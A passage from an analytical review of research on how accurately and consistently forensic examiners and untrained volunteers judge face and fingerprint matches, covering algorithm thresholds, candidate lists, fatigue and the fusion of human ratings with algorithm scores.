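The number of candidates also affects performance. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, tested inexperienced and experienced facial reviewers. According to Argueta and colleagues, the experienced group were Australian government employees who examined faces at work, and the candidate lists held 10, 50 or 100 faces. With 100 faces, both groups chose more wrong faces, found fewer matches, took longer and felt less confident.

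Correct answers tended to come quickly. Heyer and colleagues infer that people either find the match soon or, after an unsuccessful search, start to guess. If so, a slow answer is more likely to be a guess, but telling reviewers to hurry would not make them more accurate.

A longer list gives a reviewer more chances to make an error, even though the algorithm has already put the closest look-alikes at the top. If a reviewer had a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each face, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false acceptance would be about 10% for a list of 10 and 63% for a list of 100. The real increase is presumably smaller, because faces further down are easier to reject.

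A longer list includes the right person more often, but the gain can be small. On the capture-challenge prints in the NIST test, extending the list from one candidate to 100 reduced misses by less than 4 percentage points. An agency that lengthens its lists may lose more matches than it gains when reviewers overlook the right candidate or choose the wrong one.

In *Are contemporary facial recognition algorithms making human facial comparison performance worse*, Clothier, Michalski and colleagues (2024) compared candidate lists from older algorithms with lists from newer ones based on deep learning. According to a summary by Argueta and colleagues, the newer lists contained more confusable faces. People using them found the right person less often when that person was present, and rejected the whole list less often when the person was absent.

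The answer to the title's question therefore seems to be yes, but the system as a whole may still improve. As a hypothetical example, suppose an older algorithm lists the right person in 90% of searches for people in the database, and reviewers identify that person in 60% of those cases. Together they find 54% of the people they should. If a newer algorithm lists the right person in 99% of searches and reviewers identify only 55% of them, the total is about 54.5%. When the person is not in the database, closer look-alikes only lead to more wrong choices, unless the system uses a threshold to withhold weak candidates.

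### False matches from four commercial algorithms

Edakoth and colleagues studied systems that do use a threshold. They asked whether reviewers can catch an algorithm's false matches, and whether a stricter threshold makes the remaining ones harder to catch. Four commercial algorithms compared good-quality, front-facing photographs of 2,087 people. After the researchers removed twins, nearly nine million non-mated pairs remained. Each algorithm missed at most 1% of mated pairs at every threshold tested.

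The researchers set four thresholds for each algorithm, with false match rates of one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million. From each of the three score intervals between these thresholds, they took the three non-mated pairs with the highest scores. They added three mated pairs that had scored just above the strictest threshold. Each of the 801 untrained volunteers judged the 12 pairs from one algorithm, usually within ten minutes. Some pairs appeared for more than one algorithm, so the study used 39 different pairs in total.

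Volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the loosest interval, about 10% in the middle one and 21% in the strictest. Sensitivity (d′) fell from 1.81 to 1.70 and then to 1.24. For comparison, people score between 1.64 and 1.75 on short versions of the Glasgow Face Matching Test, a standard test of difficult pairs. Detection of false matches fell from about 91% in the loosest interval to 79% in the strictest, while the share missed more than doubled. At one point, the paper's discussion incorrectly states that detection fell by more than half.

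Edakoth and colleagues report that the criterion, c, fell from 0.46 to 0.18, and describe the reviewers as less biased towards "different people" in the strictest interval. This fall follows arithmetically from the fall in d′, because the study used the same mated pairs in all three intervals, which fixed the share of correct acceptances at 67%. With that share fixed, any rise in false acceptances lowers c by exactly half as much as it lowers d′. Here c fell by 0.28 and d′ by 0.57, which matches after rounding. A reviewer who applied the same standard to closer look-alikes would produce these numbers.

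The algorithms had correctly matched all the mated pairs, but reviewers accepted only 67% of them and rejected, or were unsure about, the rest. The researchers had chosen difficult mated pairs, so reviewers would normally miss fewer. Still, an organisation that lets untrained reviewers overrule matches will lose some correct ones along with the false ones.

### How many false matches remain after review

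A stricter threshold makes review less effective but leaves far fewer errors to catch. Of 10 million non-mated comparisons, for example, 10,000 would pass the loosest threshold and 1,000 would pass the next, so the interval between them would contain 9,000 false matches.

| False match rates that bound the interval | False matches in 10 million comparisons | Share that reviewers accept | False matches left |
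|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 9,000 | 8.5% | 765 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 900 | 10% | about 90 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | 90 | 21% | about 19 |

A system set to the loosest threshold would let through pairs from all three intervals, plus 10 even closer pairs of a kind that the study did not test. If reviewers accepted all 10, about 890 errors would remain after review, compared with about 29 at a threshold of one in 100,000. Raising the threshold thus cuts the algorithm's false matches by a factor of 100 and the errors that remain after review by a factor of about 30. Edakoth and colleagues warn that stricter settings increase the risk in high-security uses such as law enforcement. In their results, reviewers are more likely to accept each false match that reaches them at stricter settings, but far fewer errors remain overall.

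The acceptance rates in the table are only illustrative, because the researchers chose the hardest pairs in each interval. Those from the strictest interval were close to the one-in-a-million threshold, and those from the middle interval were close to the one-in-100,000 threshold. A typical pair in the strictest interval is probably between these two groups in difficulty. Reviewers would then accept 10% to 21% of such pairs, leaving 9 to 19 errors.

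Other features of the study probably made the acceptance rates too low. Nine of every 12 pairs were non-mated, which may have encouraged volunteers to answer "different". The screen never showed the word "match", and labels of that kind made volunteers more willing to accept non-mated pairs in the experiments with random answers. The photographs were better than many that reviewers work with.

By the earlier calculation, the closest look-alike in a search of a million other people is about as similar as the pairs that Edakoth and colleagues took from the strictest interval. Such pairs rarely reach a reviewer in a system with a strict threshold, but in police searches that return a candidate list regardless of the scores, a reviewer can expect to see one whenever the right person is not in the database.

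### Whether some algorithms are easier to check

Two algorithms can make equally few errors and still differ in how easily people catch those errors, which Edakoth and colleagues call compatibility with human review. One algorithm may wrongly match faces that people can easily tell apart, while the other wrongly matches only faces that people would confuse too. The table shows the share of each algorithm's false matches that reviewers accepted, calculated from the published values of d′ and c.

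| Algorithm | Loosest interval | Middle interval | Strictest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| B | 7% | 11% | 24% |
| C | 11% | 11% | 29% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 17% |

In the strictest interval, reviewers accepted significantly more false matches from B and C than from A and D. Edakoth and colleagues conclude that buyers should consider compatibility as well as accuracy. For a buyer, the relevant figure is the algorithm's false match rate multiplied by the share of its false matches that reviewers accept. On these figures, algorithm C would need a false match rate a little over half that of algorithm A to leave the same number of errors. False match rates can differ between algorithms by much more than that, so compatibility should rarely outweigh a large difference in accuracy.

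The study gives only weak evidence that these four algorithms differ. Each percentage in the table rests on only three pairs, so one pair of exceptionally similar strangers could explain C's result. About 200 people judged each algorithm's pairs, but that makes the measurements of difficulty precise only for those particular pairs. The order of the algorithms also changes from one interval to the next. D is among the hardest to check in the loosest interval and among the easiest in the strictest. The fall in performance from the loosest to the strictest interval is better supported, because it occurred with all four algorithms.

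### Latent prints from FBI searches

Fingerprint examiners call a misleadingly similar print from another person a close non-match. One such print misled the FBI in the Brandon Mayfield case. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, warn that growing databases expose examiners to more close non-matches. In the largest recent test, however, examiners made few false identifications.

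*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) tested 156 practising latent print examiners on prints from searches of the FBI's Next Generation Identification system. Each examiner was assigned 20 mated and 80 non-mated pairs. *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) reports that the examiners did not know this proportion and could not skip a pair, and that the 150 latents came from 23 people. The table covers all 14,224 responses, including 11,394 on non-mated pairs.

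| Response | Mated pairs | Non-mated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Latent of no value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

The 0.2% is about 23 false identifications. A single examiner made most of them, so the rate for the other 155 examiners was about 0.1% or less. No two examiners made the same false identification, so an independent second examination would probably have caught these errors. False exclusions were more common, and other examiners repeated 15% of them.

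Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that false identifications had increased since the earlier test by Ulery and colleagues, which used an older and smaller FBI system. In that test, five of 169 examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of non-mated pairs, or 0.15%. The newer test's rate is about 0.24% if latents of no value are left out, as they were in the earlier figure. With only six errors, the earlier test's true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.05% to 0.32%, so the results are compatible with no increase or with one too small to detect.

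This comparison also does not measure the full effect of selecting look-alikes, because both tests took them from enormous databases and neither included ordinary non-mated prints for contrast. Ulery and colleagues had already drawn difficult non-mated pairs from a search of 58 million people's prints. Hicklin and colleagues suggest that the precautions some agencies take with searches of the newer system may be working. A low error rate is consistent with that, but it could also mean that examiners never found the look-alikes very convincing.

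Error rates can be much higher when the look-alike is exceptionally close. *Fingerprint Error Rate on Close Non-Matches (CNMs)* (Koehler and Liu, 2020) reports on a compulsory test for 125 Chinese fingerprint agencies that included two such pairs. On one pair, 17 of 107 agencies (15.9%) made a false identification, and on the other, 27 of 96 (28.1%) did. Written comments suggest that many of the examiners who made these errors noted no important difference between the prints. Others saw differences but dismissed them as artefacts.

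The instructions followed Chinese practice in discouraging the answer "inconclusive", which probably led some unsure examiners to make errors. The pairs were also not a random sample of what a search returns. Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues (2022) point out in *Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training* that one of them had already misled 11 of 124 examiners in one study and 3 of 29 in another. The Chinese result therefore shows how examiners can perform on the worst pairs, while the FBI test is closer to an average over difficult ones. The Chinese result also suggests that verification would not catch every false identification. If two agencies independently examined the harder Chinese pair, each with a 28% chance of error, both would make the false identification about 8% of the time.

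Nobody knows how often a search returns a pair that close. Eldridge and colleagues built a library of prints from about 100 donors and had police laboratories search large databases for look-alikes. Of 467 cases chosen at random from the library, only 35 produced a look-alike that both the examiner who ran the search and the research team considered good. The team still cropped the latents to remove obvious differences before using them in an experiment. An AFIS can apparently give a high score to a print that an examiner sees at once is not a match, which may be one reason false identifications were so rare in the FBI test.

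The experiment also showed how hard it is to predict which prints examiners will misjudge. Ten experts had listed areas of the finger and palm where they expected close non-matches, such as deltas and groups of ridge endings that run in the same direction. Between 40 and 47 examiners then judged each pair, with no option to answer "inconclusive". They made very few false identifications, but they made more on prints from ordinary handling than on prints from the areas the experts had chosen. The examiners knew the study was about close non-matches, so they were probably more careful than usual. They also disagreed about which pairs were close, and there was no non-mated pair that most of them considered a close non-match.

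## Consistency and fatigue in repeat tests and long sessions

Examiners who disagree about which prints are close may also change their own answers a few months later. Repeatability is how often one examiner reaches the same conclusion about the same pair twice, and reproducibility is how often different examiners reach the same conclusion about it. Neither measures accuracy. An examiner who called every pair inconclusive would be perfectly repeatable, and two examiners can agree because both mistook the same look-alike for a match.

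People often recommend algorithms because software doesn't tire and gives the same result when a comparison is repeated, so it helps to know how much examiners tire and how often they change their conclusions. The rate of changed conclusions is also a baseline for experiments on advice. If examiners change one conclusion in ten on a repeat test without advice, a researcher can't attribute every change after advice to the advice.

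### Retesting fingerprint examiners after seven months

*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) retested 72 of the 169 examiners from the team's earlier accuracy test. About seven months after that test, each examiner judged 25 of the same fingerprint pairs, 16 of them mated. The researchers did not tell the examiners that they had seen the prints before.

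The table omits pairs the examiner originally got wrong, which the researchers sampled separately. "No conclusion" covers inconclusive answers and latent prints with too little detail.

| First conclusion | Number | Repeated | Changed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification of a mated pair | 265 | 89.1% | No conclusion (20), exclusion (9) |
| No conclusion on a mated pair | 527 | 90.9% | Identification (33), exclusion (15) |
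| Exclusion of a non-mated pair | 470 | 90.6% | No conclusion (44) |
| No conclusion on a non-mated pair | 175 | 73.1% | Exclusion (47) |

Most changes were between a definite answer and no conclusion. Only nine of the 265 correct identifications became false exclusions, and no examiner made a new false identification in 645 judgements of non-mated pairs.

Examiners changed their answers on 46 of the 389 mated pairs. Of these, 44 were among the 132 pairs that had divided examiners in the original test. Examiners had agreed unanimously about whether to identify the other 257 pairs, and they later changed their minds on only two of those. They could often tell which decisions they were less likely to repeat. They repeated 92% of the identifications they had rated as medium or easier, but only 69% of those they had rated as difficult.

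The seven-month interval explains little of the inconsistency. When examiners saw the same latent twice within the original test, typically a week apart, they repeated 92.2% of their decisions about whether it was good enough for an identification. After seven months, they repeated 89.7%.

Ulery and colleagues also retested examiners on 226 mated pairs that they had wrongly excluded. The examiners repeated 68 of these errors (30%). Errors unrelated to the pair or the examiner would have recurred at about the examiners' overall false exclusion rate of 8.8%, so these errors depended at least partly on the pair, the examiner or both.

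The researchers estimate that a different examiner would have repeated only 19% of these errors, so independent verification would catch about 81% of them, compared with 70% for a second look by the same examiner. These figures are generous because they count any answer other than exclusion as a catch. On their second look, the same examiners correctly identified only 47 of the 226 pairs and called most of the rest inconclusive.

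Examiners repeated none of the four false identifications that the researchers retested. That is weak evidence that such errors are random. If examiners repeated them 30% of the time, as they did false exclusions, there would still be a 24% chance of seeing no repeats in four attempts.

### Personal decision thresholds

*Why do latent fingerprint examiners differ in their conclusions?* (Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues, 2020) attributes much of the disagreement to differences in how much detail examiners require before reaching a conclusion. The paper calls this requirement an implicit decision threshold, because no rule sets it and examiners may not be able to describe it. This threshold resembles the criterion, c, except that each examiner has separate thresholds for calling a latent usable, for identifying and for excluding.

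To measure these thresholds, the researchers predicted each decision in the original accuracy test twice. They first used only the majority view of the other examiners, then added how readily the examiner in question reached that kind of decision on other prints. They left out prints on which everyone agreed.

| Decision | Wrong predictions, majority view only | Wrong predictions, examiner's tendency added |
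|---|---|---|
| Whether a latent is usable for identification | 19% | 14% |
| Whether to exclude a non-mated pair | 20% | 15% |
| Whether to identify a mated pair | 20% | 18% |

Personal thresholds thus explain about a quarter of the decisions that differed from the majority on usability and exclusion, but only about a tenth on identification. The phrase "much of the disagreement" is fair for usability and exclusion but an overstatement for identification.

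Examiners' inconsistency with themselves accounts for most of what remains, at least for usability. Suppose an examiner has a probability p of calling a particular latent usable, and judges it twice independently. The chance of two different answers is

1 − [p² + (1 − p)²]

If an examiner choosing between two answers gives one of them with probability p each time, independently, the chance that the answer changes on a repeat test is 2p(1 − p). This is 18% if p is 0.9 and 50% if p is 0.5. Examiners changed their answers at rates close to those this formula predicts. They were most likely to change their minds about prints near their own threshold, and they took longer over those prints.

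An examiner with an unusual threshold can still be accurate. One examiner identified 69% of mated pairs when others identified 41% of the same pairs, and made slightly fewer false exclusions. Another wrongly excluded 33% of mated pairs when others excluded 5.5%. Both reached definite conclusions more often than their colleagues, but the first seems to have been more skilled and the second more willing to risk an error. Many examiners would not know which of the two they resembled. In the accuracy test, 65% were unaware of ever having made a false exclusion, and 72% of those made at least one during the test.

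Examiners may miss some identifications because they search less. In *Characterizing missed identifications and errors in latent fingerprint comparisons using eye-tracking data*, Busey, Heise and colleagues (2021) recorded the eye movements of 121 examiners in 1,444 difficult comparisons. When examiners missed an identification that most others made, they tended to have spent less time and looked at fewer regions of the prints. This is only a correlation, and examiners may also give up sooner on prints in which they see little.

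The usual three conclusions don't show how close an examiner is to a threshold. In the eye-tracking test, examiners could also say that an answer was borderline or that they leaned one way, which gave seven possible answers. According to Hicklin and colleagues, pairs of examiners agreed exactly 59% of the time when the researchers grouped the answers into three. With all seven answers, exact agreement fell to 40%, and directly opposite answers fell from 7% to 3%. The researchers had chosen comparisons that were likely to divide examiners, so agreement in ordinary work should be higher. An algorithm's advice could therefore change the reported conclusion of an examiner who is near a threshold, while the same influence on a more certain examiner would not appear in the record.

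Agreement among a few examiners is also weaker evidence than it may appear. The same test included seven pairs on which 9 to 15 examiners had previously all agreed. After 25 to 34 more examiners judged each pair, at least one examiner had disagreed on every pair. Across three tests, the researchers found four pairs on which more than one examiner made the same false identification, so they withdrew their earlier suggestion that independent verification would have caught such errors.

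Examiners seem to differ in casework too. *Latent Print Comparison and Examiner Conclusions* (Gardner, Kelley and Neuman, 2020) covers a year of work by 17 certified examiners at the Houston Forensic Science Center. One examiner reported a possible match in 13.3% of AFIS results and another in 27.1%. Each examiner handled different prints, which may explain some of the difference, but the gap still suggests that a search's outcome depends partly on who reads the candidate list.

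### Repeat tests with new case information

A retest can also measure the effect of outside information. In *Why Experts Make Errors*, Dror and Charlton (2006) gave six latent print examiners pairs of prints from real criminal cases that the same examiners had already judged. The examiners believed these were new cases. They had identified half the pairs and excluded the other half. Some pairs now came with biasing case information, such as a confession, and others served as controls.

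Six examiners made 48 judgements and changed six of their earlier conclusions. Only two examiners were fully consistent. Changes were most common on difficult pairs and when the examiner had received case information.

Six changes in 48 is 12.5%, close to the roughly 10% of correct identifications and exclusions that examiners changed in the seven-month retest, where they had no case information. The total alone therefore doesn't show that the case information had an effect. Showing that would require comparing the changes in the biased pairs with those in the controls, and six changes are too few for a reliable comparison. If there were as many biased pairs as controls, a split of five to one or more extreme would occur by chance about one time in five.

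A separate experiment by Dror, Charlton and Péron, which The Psychologist summarised, used a stronger misleading context and produced a clearer result. Only one of five examiners still called the pair a match. Three now said that the prints did not match, and one could not decide. If each examiner had a 10% chance of changing their conclusion, four or more would do so in about one in 2,000 such experiments. But if the prints were borderline for all five, and each had an even chance of changing, this would happen in about one in five. The experiment is good evidence that context can reverse an expert's conclusion, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often this happens.

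### Long sessions of comparing faces

In the experiments on long sessions, students judged pairs of faces without an algorithm's help. In *Face matching in a long task* (2015), Alenezi, Bindemann and colleagues had each student make 1,000 judgements, half of them on mated pairs. In one experiment, 25 students took a five-minute break after every 200 pairs. In another, 25 students moved to a different room instead. The UK Border Force had suggested both measures.

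Fysh and Bindemann (2017), in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, tested 80 students in one experiment and 60 in another. They used 200 face pairs, only 15 or 16 of them non-mated, and varied the time targets from block to block.

The table compares an early and a late stage of each experiment. For Alenezi and colleagues, these are the blocks around the first and last break or room change. For Fysh and Bindemann, they are the first and last blocks. d′ and c are calculated from the group averages.

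| Experiment | Mated pairs right | Non-mated pairs right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 judgements, rest breaks | 84% to 86% | 73% to 60% | 1.62 to 1.32 | −0.20 to −0.40 |
| 1,000 judgements, room changes | 81% to 87% | 72% to 64% | 1.45 to 1.51 | −0.15 to −0.39 |
| 200 judgements, 80 students | 66% to 81% | 74% to 53% | 1.06 to 0.95 | 0.12 to −0.40 |
| 200 judgements, 60 students | 67% to 76% | 63% to 54% | 0.77 to 0.81 | −0.05 to −0.30 |

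The students became more willing to answer "same" in every experiment, with the criterion falling by 0.2 to 0.5. This was about as much as it moved in most of the random-label experiments when the label switched from "different" to "same". Sensitivity fell significantly only in the experiment with rest breaks. There is therefore stronger evidence that long sessions shift the criterion than that they reduce sensitivity, although sensitivity may also fall somewhat after hundreds of judgements.

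Each experiment's result has an alternative explanation that the others help to rule out. Alenezi and colleagues showed the same 200 pairs five times, so familiarity may have made the faces seem alike, but Fysh and Bindemann never repeated a pair. Fysh and Bindemann told students that non-mated pairs would be rarer, so the students may have learned to expect a match, but half of Alenezi and colleagues' pairs were non-mated. *Matching Faces Against the Clock* (Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues, 2016) also found a growing bias towards "same", again with equal numbers of mated and non-mated pairs.

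Ordinary fatigue may not be the cause. Fysh and Bindemann's students took only about 3 seconds per pair even when they had 8, so they probably finished in about 15 minutes. By the end, Alenezi's students were getting about a minute of rest for every two minutes of work, but they did not do significantly better just after a break than just before it. They also did not do significantly better than a group without breaks from an earlier experiment by Alenezi and Bindemann (2013), in *The effect of feedback on face matching accuracy*. Students who changed rooms were slightly more likely to answer "same" after each move.

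Groups of 25 students may have been too small to show a modest benefit of rest. The students also sped up, from about 3.5 seconds per correct answer around the first break to 2.2 seconds around the last. They may have lost interest, and a border officer has stronger reasons to keep looking carefully.

When Fysh and Bindemann set a target of 4 seconds or less per pair, sensitivity fell slightly, and in one of the two experiments the criterion also moved towards "same". Time on task had a larger effect. In their first experiment, students wrongly accepted 26% of non-mated pairs in the first block and 47% in the last.

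Alenezi and colleagues suggest that airports could offset this bias by setting electronic gates to reject more travellers. They add that this would be complicated, because an officer's bias grows during a session while the gate's threshold stays the same. A stricter gate would also send officers some additional impostors but many more honest travellers, so impostors would make up a smaller share of the people they check. If officers learn to expect matches, that could strengthen the bias.

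### Poor sleep and tired professionals

Poor sleep seems to lower accuracy without biasing errors in one direction. Beattie, Walsh and colleagues (2016), in *Perceptual impairment in face identification with poor sleep*, gave the 40-pair Glasgow Face Matching Test to 102 visitors at a science centre, 25 of whom reported symptoms of insomnia. Those 25 were somewhat less accurate than the others (p = 0.05), mainly because they accepted more non-mated pairs. They were also more confident in their wrong answers.

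In a second experiment, the researchers compared 25 people who had slept no more than 6.5 hours on each of the previous three nights with 25 who had slept at least 7. The short sleepers again did worse, but this time mainly because they missed mated pairs. They were no less confident than the others.

A consistent shift in criterion would have produced the same type of error both times. Lower accuracy without a consistent type of error fits a loss of sensitivity better, although Beattie and colleagues did not report d′ or c. They also did not control how long anyone slept, so anxiety or low mood could explain both the poor sleep and the errors.

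For comparison, the review *Fatigue in radiology* describes an experiment in which 40 radiologists and trainees looked for bone fractures before and after a day of clinical work. Their AUC fell from 0.885 to 0.852. AUC doesn't depend on where a person sets the criterion, so this was a loss of sensitivity, equivalent to a fall in d′ from about 1.70 to 1.48.

It is unclear whether forensic examiners suffer a similar loss. In *The Impact of Fatigue on Decision‐Making in the Footwear Examination*, 12 qualified examiners compared shoe impressions in the morning and the afternoon. As a group, they showed no significant difference in performance or eye movements between morning and afternoon, but 12 people are too few to rule out a loss of the size found in radiology. *The impact of fatigue on latent print examinations* (2015), by Thomas Busey of Indiana University and colleagues, studied fatigue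 in fingerprint examiners through their behaviour and eye movements.

Long, repetitive sessions mainly shift the reviewer's criterion towards "same", while the evidence on poor sleep and long working days points to lower sensitivity. A supervisor who sees more false acceptances late in a shift can't tell whether the criterion has shifted or sensitivity has fallen without also checking how many mated pairs the reviewer accepts.

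### How consistent algorithms are

A fixed version of a face recognition algorithm should give the same score whenever it compares the same two files, so its repeatability should be 100%, compared with about 90% for fingerprint examiners. Not all forensic software is this stable. FRStat's result, for example, varies slightly from one run to the next.

Agencies rarely compare the same two files twice. A new photograph of the same traveller gives a new score, and a poor photograph can cause the algorithm to miss a true match, as NIST's results for kiosk images show.

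The decision can also change while the images stay the same. A pair with a score of 90 is a match at a threshold of 80 but not at 99. The scale of the scores can change between software versions, so an agency that updates its software but keeps the old threshold may unintentionally change its false match rate. The agency can reproduce an old result only if it has recorded the software version, the threshold and the exact image files.

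When a latent print search relies on minutiae marked by an examiner, the same print can produce a different candidate list on another day or with another examiner. Ulery and colleagues cite earlier research in which the number of minutiae examiners found varied from test to retest and increased with training. The best current software depends less on these marks, since the leading algorithm in NIST's test did just as well from the image alone.

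Algorithms also disagree, much as examiners do. Given their success rates, the first and tenth algorithms in NIST's ranking must have differed on at least nine of the 285 FBI casework prints. In Houston, Gardner and colleagues found that searches of the county and federal systems were nearly five times as likely to produce a possible match as searches of the state system. But the three systems presumably hold different people's prints, so this gap is weak evidence of a difference between the algorithms.

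Perfect repeatability also makes errors harder to find. When fingerprint examiners looked again at pairs they had wrongly excluded, they gave a different answer 70% of the time. An algorithm that wrongly rejects a pair will reject it every time it compares the same files at the same settings, so repeating the comparison won't expose the error. Errors also recur across cases if the same conditions are met. An algorithm that gives high scores to photos of different people taken at a certain angle in a certain light will do so at every agency that uses that version.

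An algorithm's repeatable error is much easier to study than an examiner's occasional lapse, because engineers can reproduce it, and they may be able to correct it for everyone at once. Until they do, an agency needs a different algorithm or a person to catch the error. Neither is a fully independent check, because pairs that are hard for one algorithm or examiner tend to be hard for others.

### Consistency with an algorithm's help

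Neither the examiners in Ulery and colleagues' retest nor the students in the long sessions had an algorithm's answer to consult, so their results do not show whether advice makes examiners more consistent or protects them when they are tired. Mueller and colleagues' experiments come closer to testing this, since volunteers who saw only the algorithm's "match" or "mismatch" still became more likely to answer "same" during the session. But that algorithm was always right, and the volunteers did not judge the same pairs again later.

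Shared advice should make examiners agree more often when it is right and share more errors when it is wrong. The invented reviewer from the earlier example wrongly accepts 20% of non-mated pairs without advice and 35% when the screen shows "same". If two such reviewers judge independently, they would both accept a given non-mated pair 4% of the time without advice and about 12% of the time when both see a false "same". On a mated pair, a correct "same" raises the chance that both accept from 64% to 81%. A laboratory that measured only agreement could mistake the effect of the advice for an improvement in its examiners.

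Dror and Charlton's design could separate the algorithm's influence from examiners' ordinary inconsistency. Examiners would judge the same pairs twice, several months apart, with the algorithm's answer reversed on some pairs and unchanged on the rest. The unchanged pairs would show how often examiners change their minds anyway, and any additional changes on the reversed pairs would measure the algorithm's influence. At a normal rate of change of about 10%, the test would need hundreds of judgements rather than 48.

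## Studies that combine separate human and algorithm judgements

People in the advice experiments often overruled the algorithm when it was right. Fusion prevents this because a formula combines the two judgements. Fusion studies measure how much examiners add to an algorithm, not how its advice affects them.

### Putting a rating and a score on one scale

The examiner first rates each pair, for example from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). A researcher then converts the algorithm's similarity scores to the same scale. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, use the formula

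ŝ = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min) × (h_max − h_min) + h_min

where s is the score, s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest scores in the test, and h_min and h_max are the lowest and highest ratings that people gave. The fused judgement is the average of the converted score and the examiner's rating.

If the algorithm's scores in a test run from 0.2 to 0.8, a score of 0.65 becomes +1.5 on the rating scale. If the examiner rated the pair −1, the average is +0.25, a slight leaning towards "same".

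The conversion depends heavily on the lowest and highest scores. If one pair in the test had scored 1.4, the score of 0.65 would become −0.75. The other scores would also move closer together, so they would have less effect when combined with the examiner's ratings. A laboratory with only one case has no lowest and highest scores to use, so it would need a fixed set of reference pairs.

Someone who uses only the ends of the rating scale has more influence on an average than someone who stays near the middle, whichever of them is more accurate. An examiner who answers "inconclusive" contributes a zero, so the algorithm's score alone determines whether the average is above or below zero. If the laboratory treats every average above zero as a match, the examiner's "inconclusive" becomes an identification whenever the algorithm's score is positive. Most fusion studies report the AUC, which doesn't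 require a threshold, so their results don't show this problem.

### When an average beats the better judge

The bell-curve model behind d′ can predict when averaging helps. Suppose both judges' impressions are scaled so that each bell curve has a standard deviation of 1. Let d₁ and d₂ be the judges' sensitivities, and let ρ be the correlation between their impressions of pairs of the same kind. ρ is positive if mated pairs that look unusually different to one judge also tend to look different to the other, and non-mated pairs that look alike to one tend to look alike to the other.

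For the average of the two impressions, the centres of the mated and non-mated curves are (d₁ + d₂)/2 apart, and each curve has a standard deviation of √[(1 + ρ)/2]. Dividing the first by the second gives the sensitivity of the average:

d_average = (d₁ + d₂) / √[2(1 + ρ)]

A weighted average can do better. The best weights are proportional to d₁ − ρd₂ for the first judge and d₂ − ρd₁ for the second, and they give

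d_best = √[(d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)]

The table applies both formulas to an algorithm with a sensitivity of 3 and an examiner with a sensitivity of 2.

| Correlation ρ | Plain average | Best weighting | Best weights, algorithm to examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.54 | 3.61 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 2 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.89 | 3.06 | 4 to 1 |

If the examiner's and algorithm's errors are uncorrelated, simple averaging raises sensitivity from 3, for the algorithm alone, to 3.54. With a neutral criterion, the error rate falls from 6.7% to 3.9%. If the correlation is 0.5, sensitivity drops to 2.89 and the error rate rises to 7.4%, so the laboratory would do better to use the algorithm alone. In this example, averaging helps only when the correlation is below about 0.39.

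More generally, a plain average beats the better judge only if the weaker judge's sensitivity is more than √[2(1 + ρ)] − 1 times the better judge's. This threshold is 41% when ρ is 0 and 73% when ρ is 0.5.

The best weighting of human and algorithm judgements never does worse than the better of the two alone, but finding it requires knowing the sensitivity of each and the correlation between them for the type of material being compared. Weights estimated from a few dozen pairs could easily be wrong enough to lose the small advantage that the best weighting has over a plain average.

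### Early experiments with seven algorithms

O'Toole, Abdi and colleagues (2007), in *Fusing Face-Verification Algorithms and Humans*, estimated the weights from data using partial least squares regression. Seven algorithms from a 2005 US government competition had scored pairs of face photographs taken in different lighting, and people had rated the same pairs from 1 to 5. The researchers had picked pairs that were difficult for a simple algorithm, and three of the seven algorithms were more accurate than the people.

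*Face Recognition by Humans and Machines* (O'Toole, 2011) reports that the best algorithm alone was wrong 12% of the time, and a weighted combination of all seven was wrong 6% of the time. Adding people's ratings as if they came from an eighth algorithm reduced the error rate to 0.3%. The researchers tested the weights on data they had not used to estimate them, so the improvement is not simply a result of fitting the weights to the right answers. It suggests that people and the algorithms of that time made mistakes on largely different pairs.

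O'Toole, Jiang and colleagues (2006), in *Fusing Individual Algorithms and Humans Improves Face Recognition Accuracy*, combined one person's judgements with one algorithm's at a time. Errors fell by an average of 47% compared with the algorithm alone. That comparison overstates the benefit of fusion, because four of the seven algorithms were less accurate than people, and a poor algorithm's results would improve even if the formula just copied the person's answers. The best balance between person and algorithm varied widely between pairings, so a laboratory that wanted the best weights would have to estimate them separately for each examiner.

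### Facial examiners and algorithms from 2015 to 2017

Those experiments came before deep learning and did not include facial examiners. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, tested 184 people and four neural networks on 20 difficult pairs, 12 of them mated. Everyone except the students had three months and could use image software. The facial examiners and reviewers worked with their usual tools and methods. (The reviewers in this test had professional training but used faster methods than the examiners.)

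| Group or algorithm | People | AUC (median for people) |
|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2015 | – | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2016 | – | 0.76 |
| Weaker algorithm from 2017 | – | 0.85 |
| Best algorithm from 2017 | – | 0.96 |

When the researchers averaged each facial examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's scores, the median AUC rose to 1.0, significantly higher than when they averaged two examiners' ratings. An examiner combined with the 2016 algorithm or the weaker 2017 one did about as well as two examiners together. The 2015 algorithm brought no improvement. The formula for a plain average predicts this, because that algorithm's AUC of 0.68 corresponds to only about a third of the median examiner's sensitivity.

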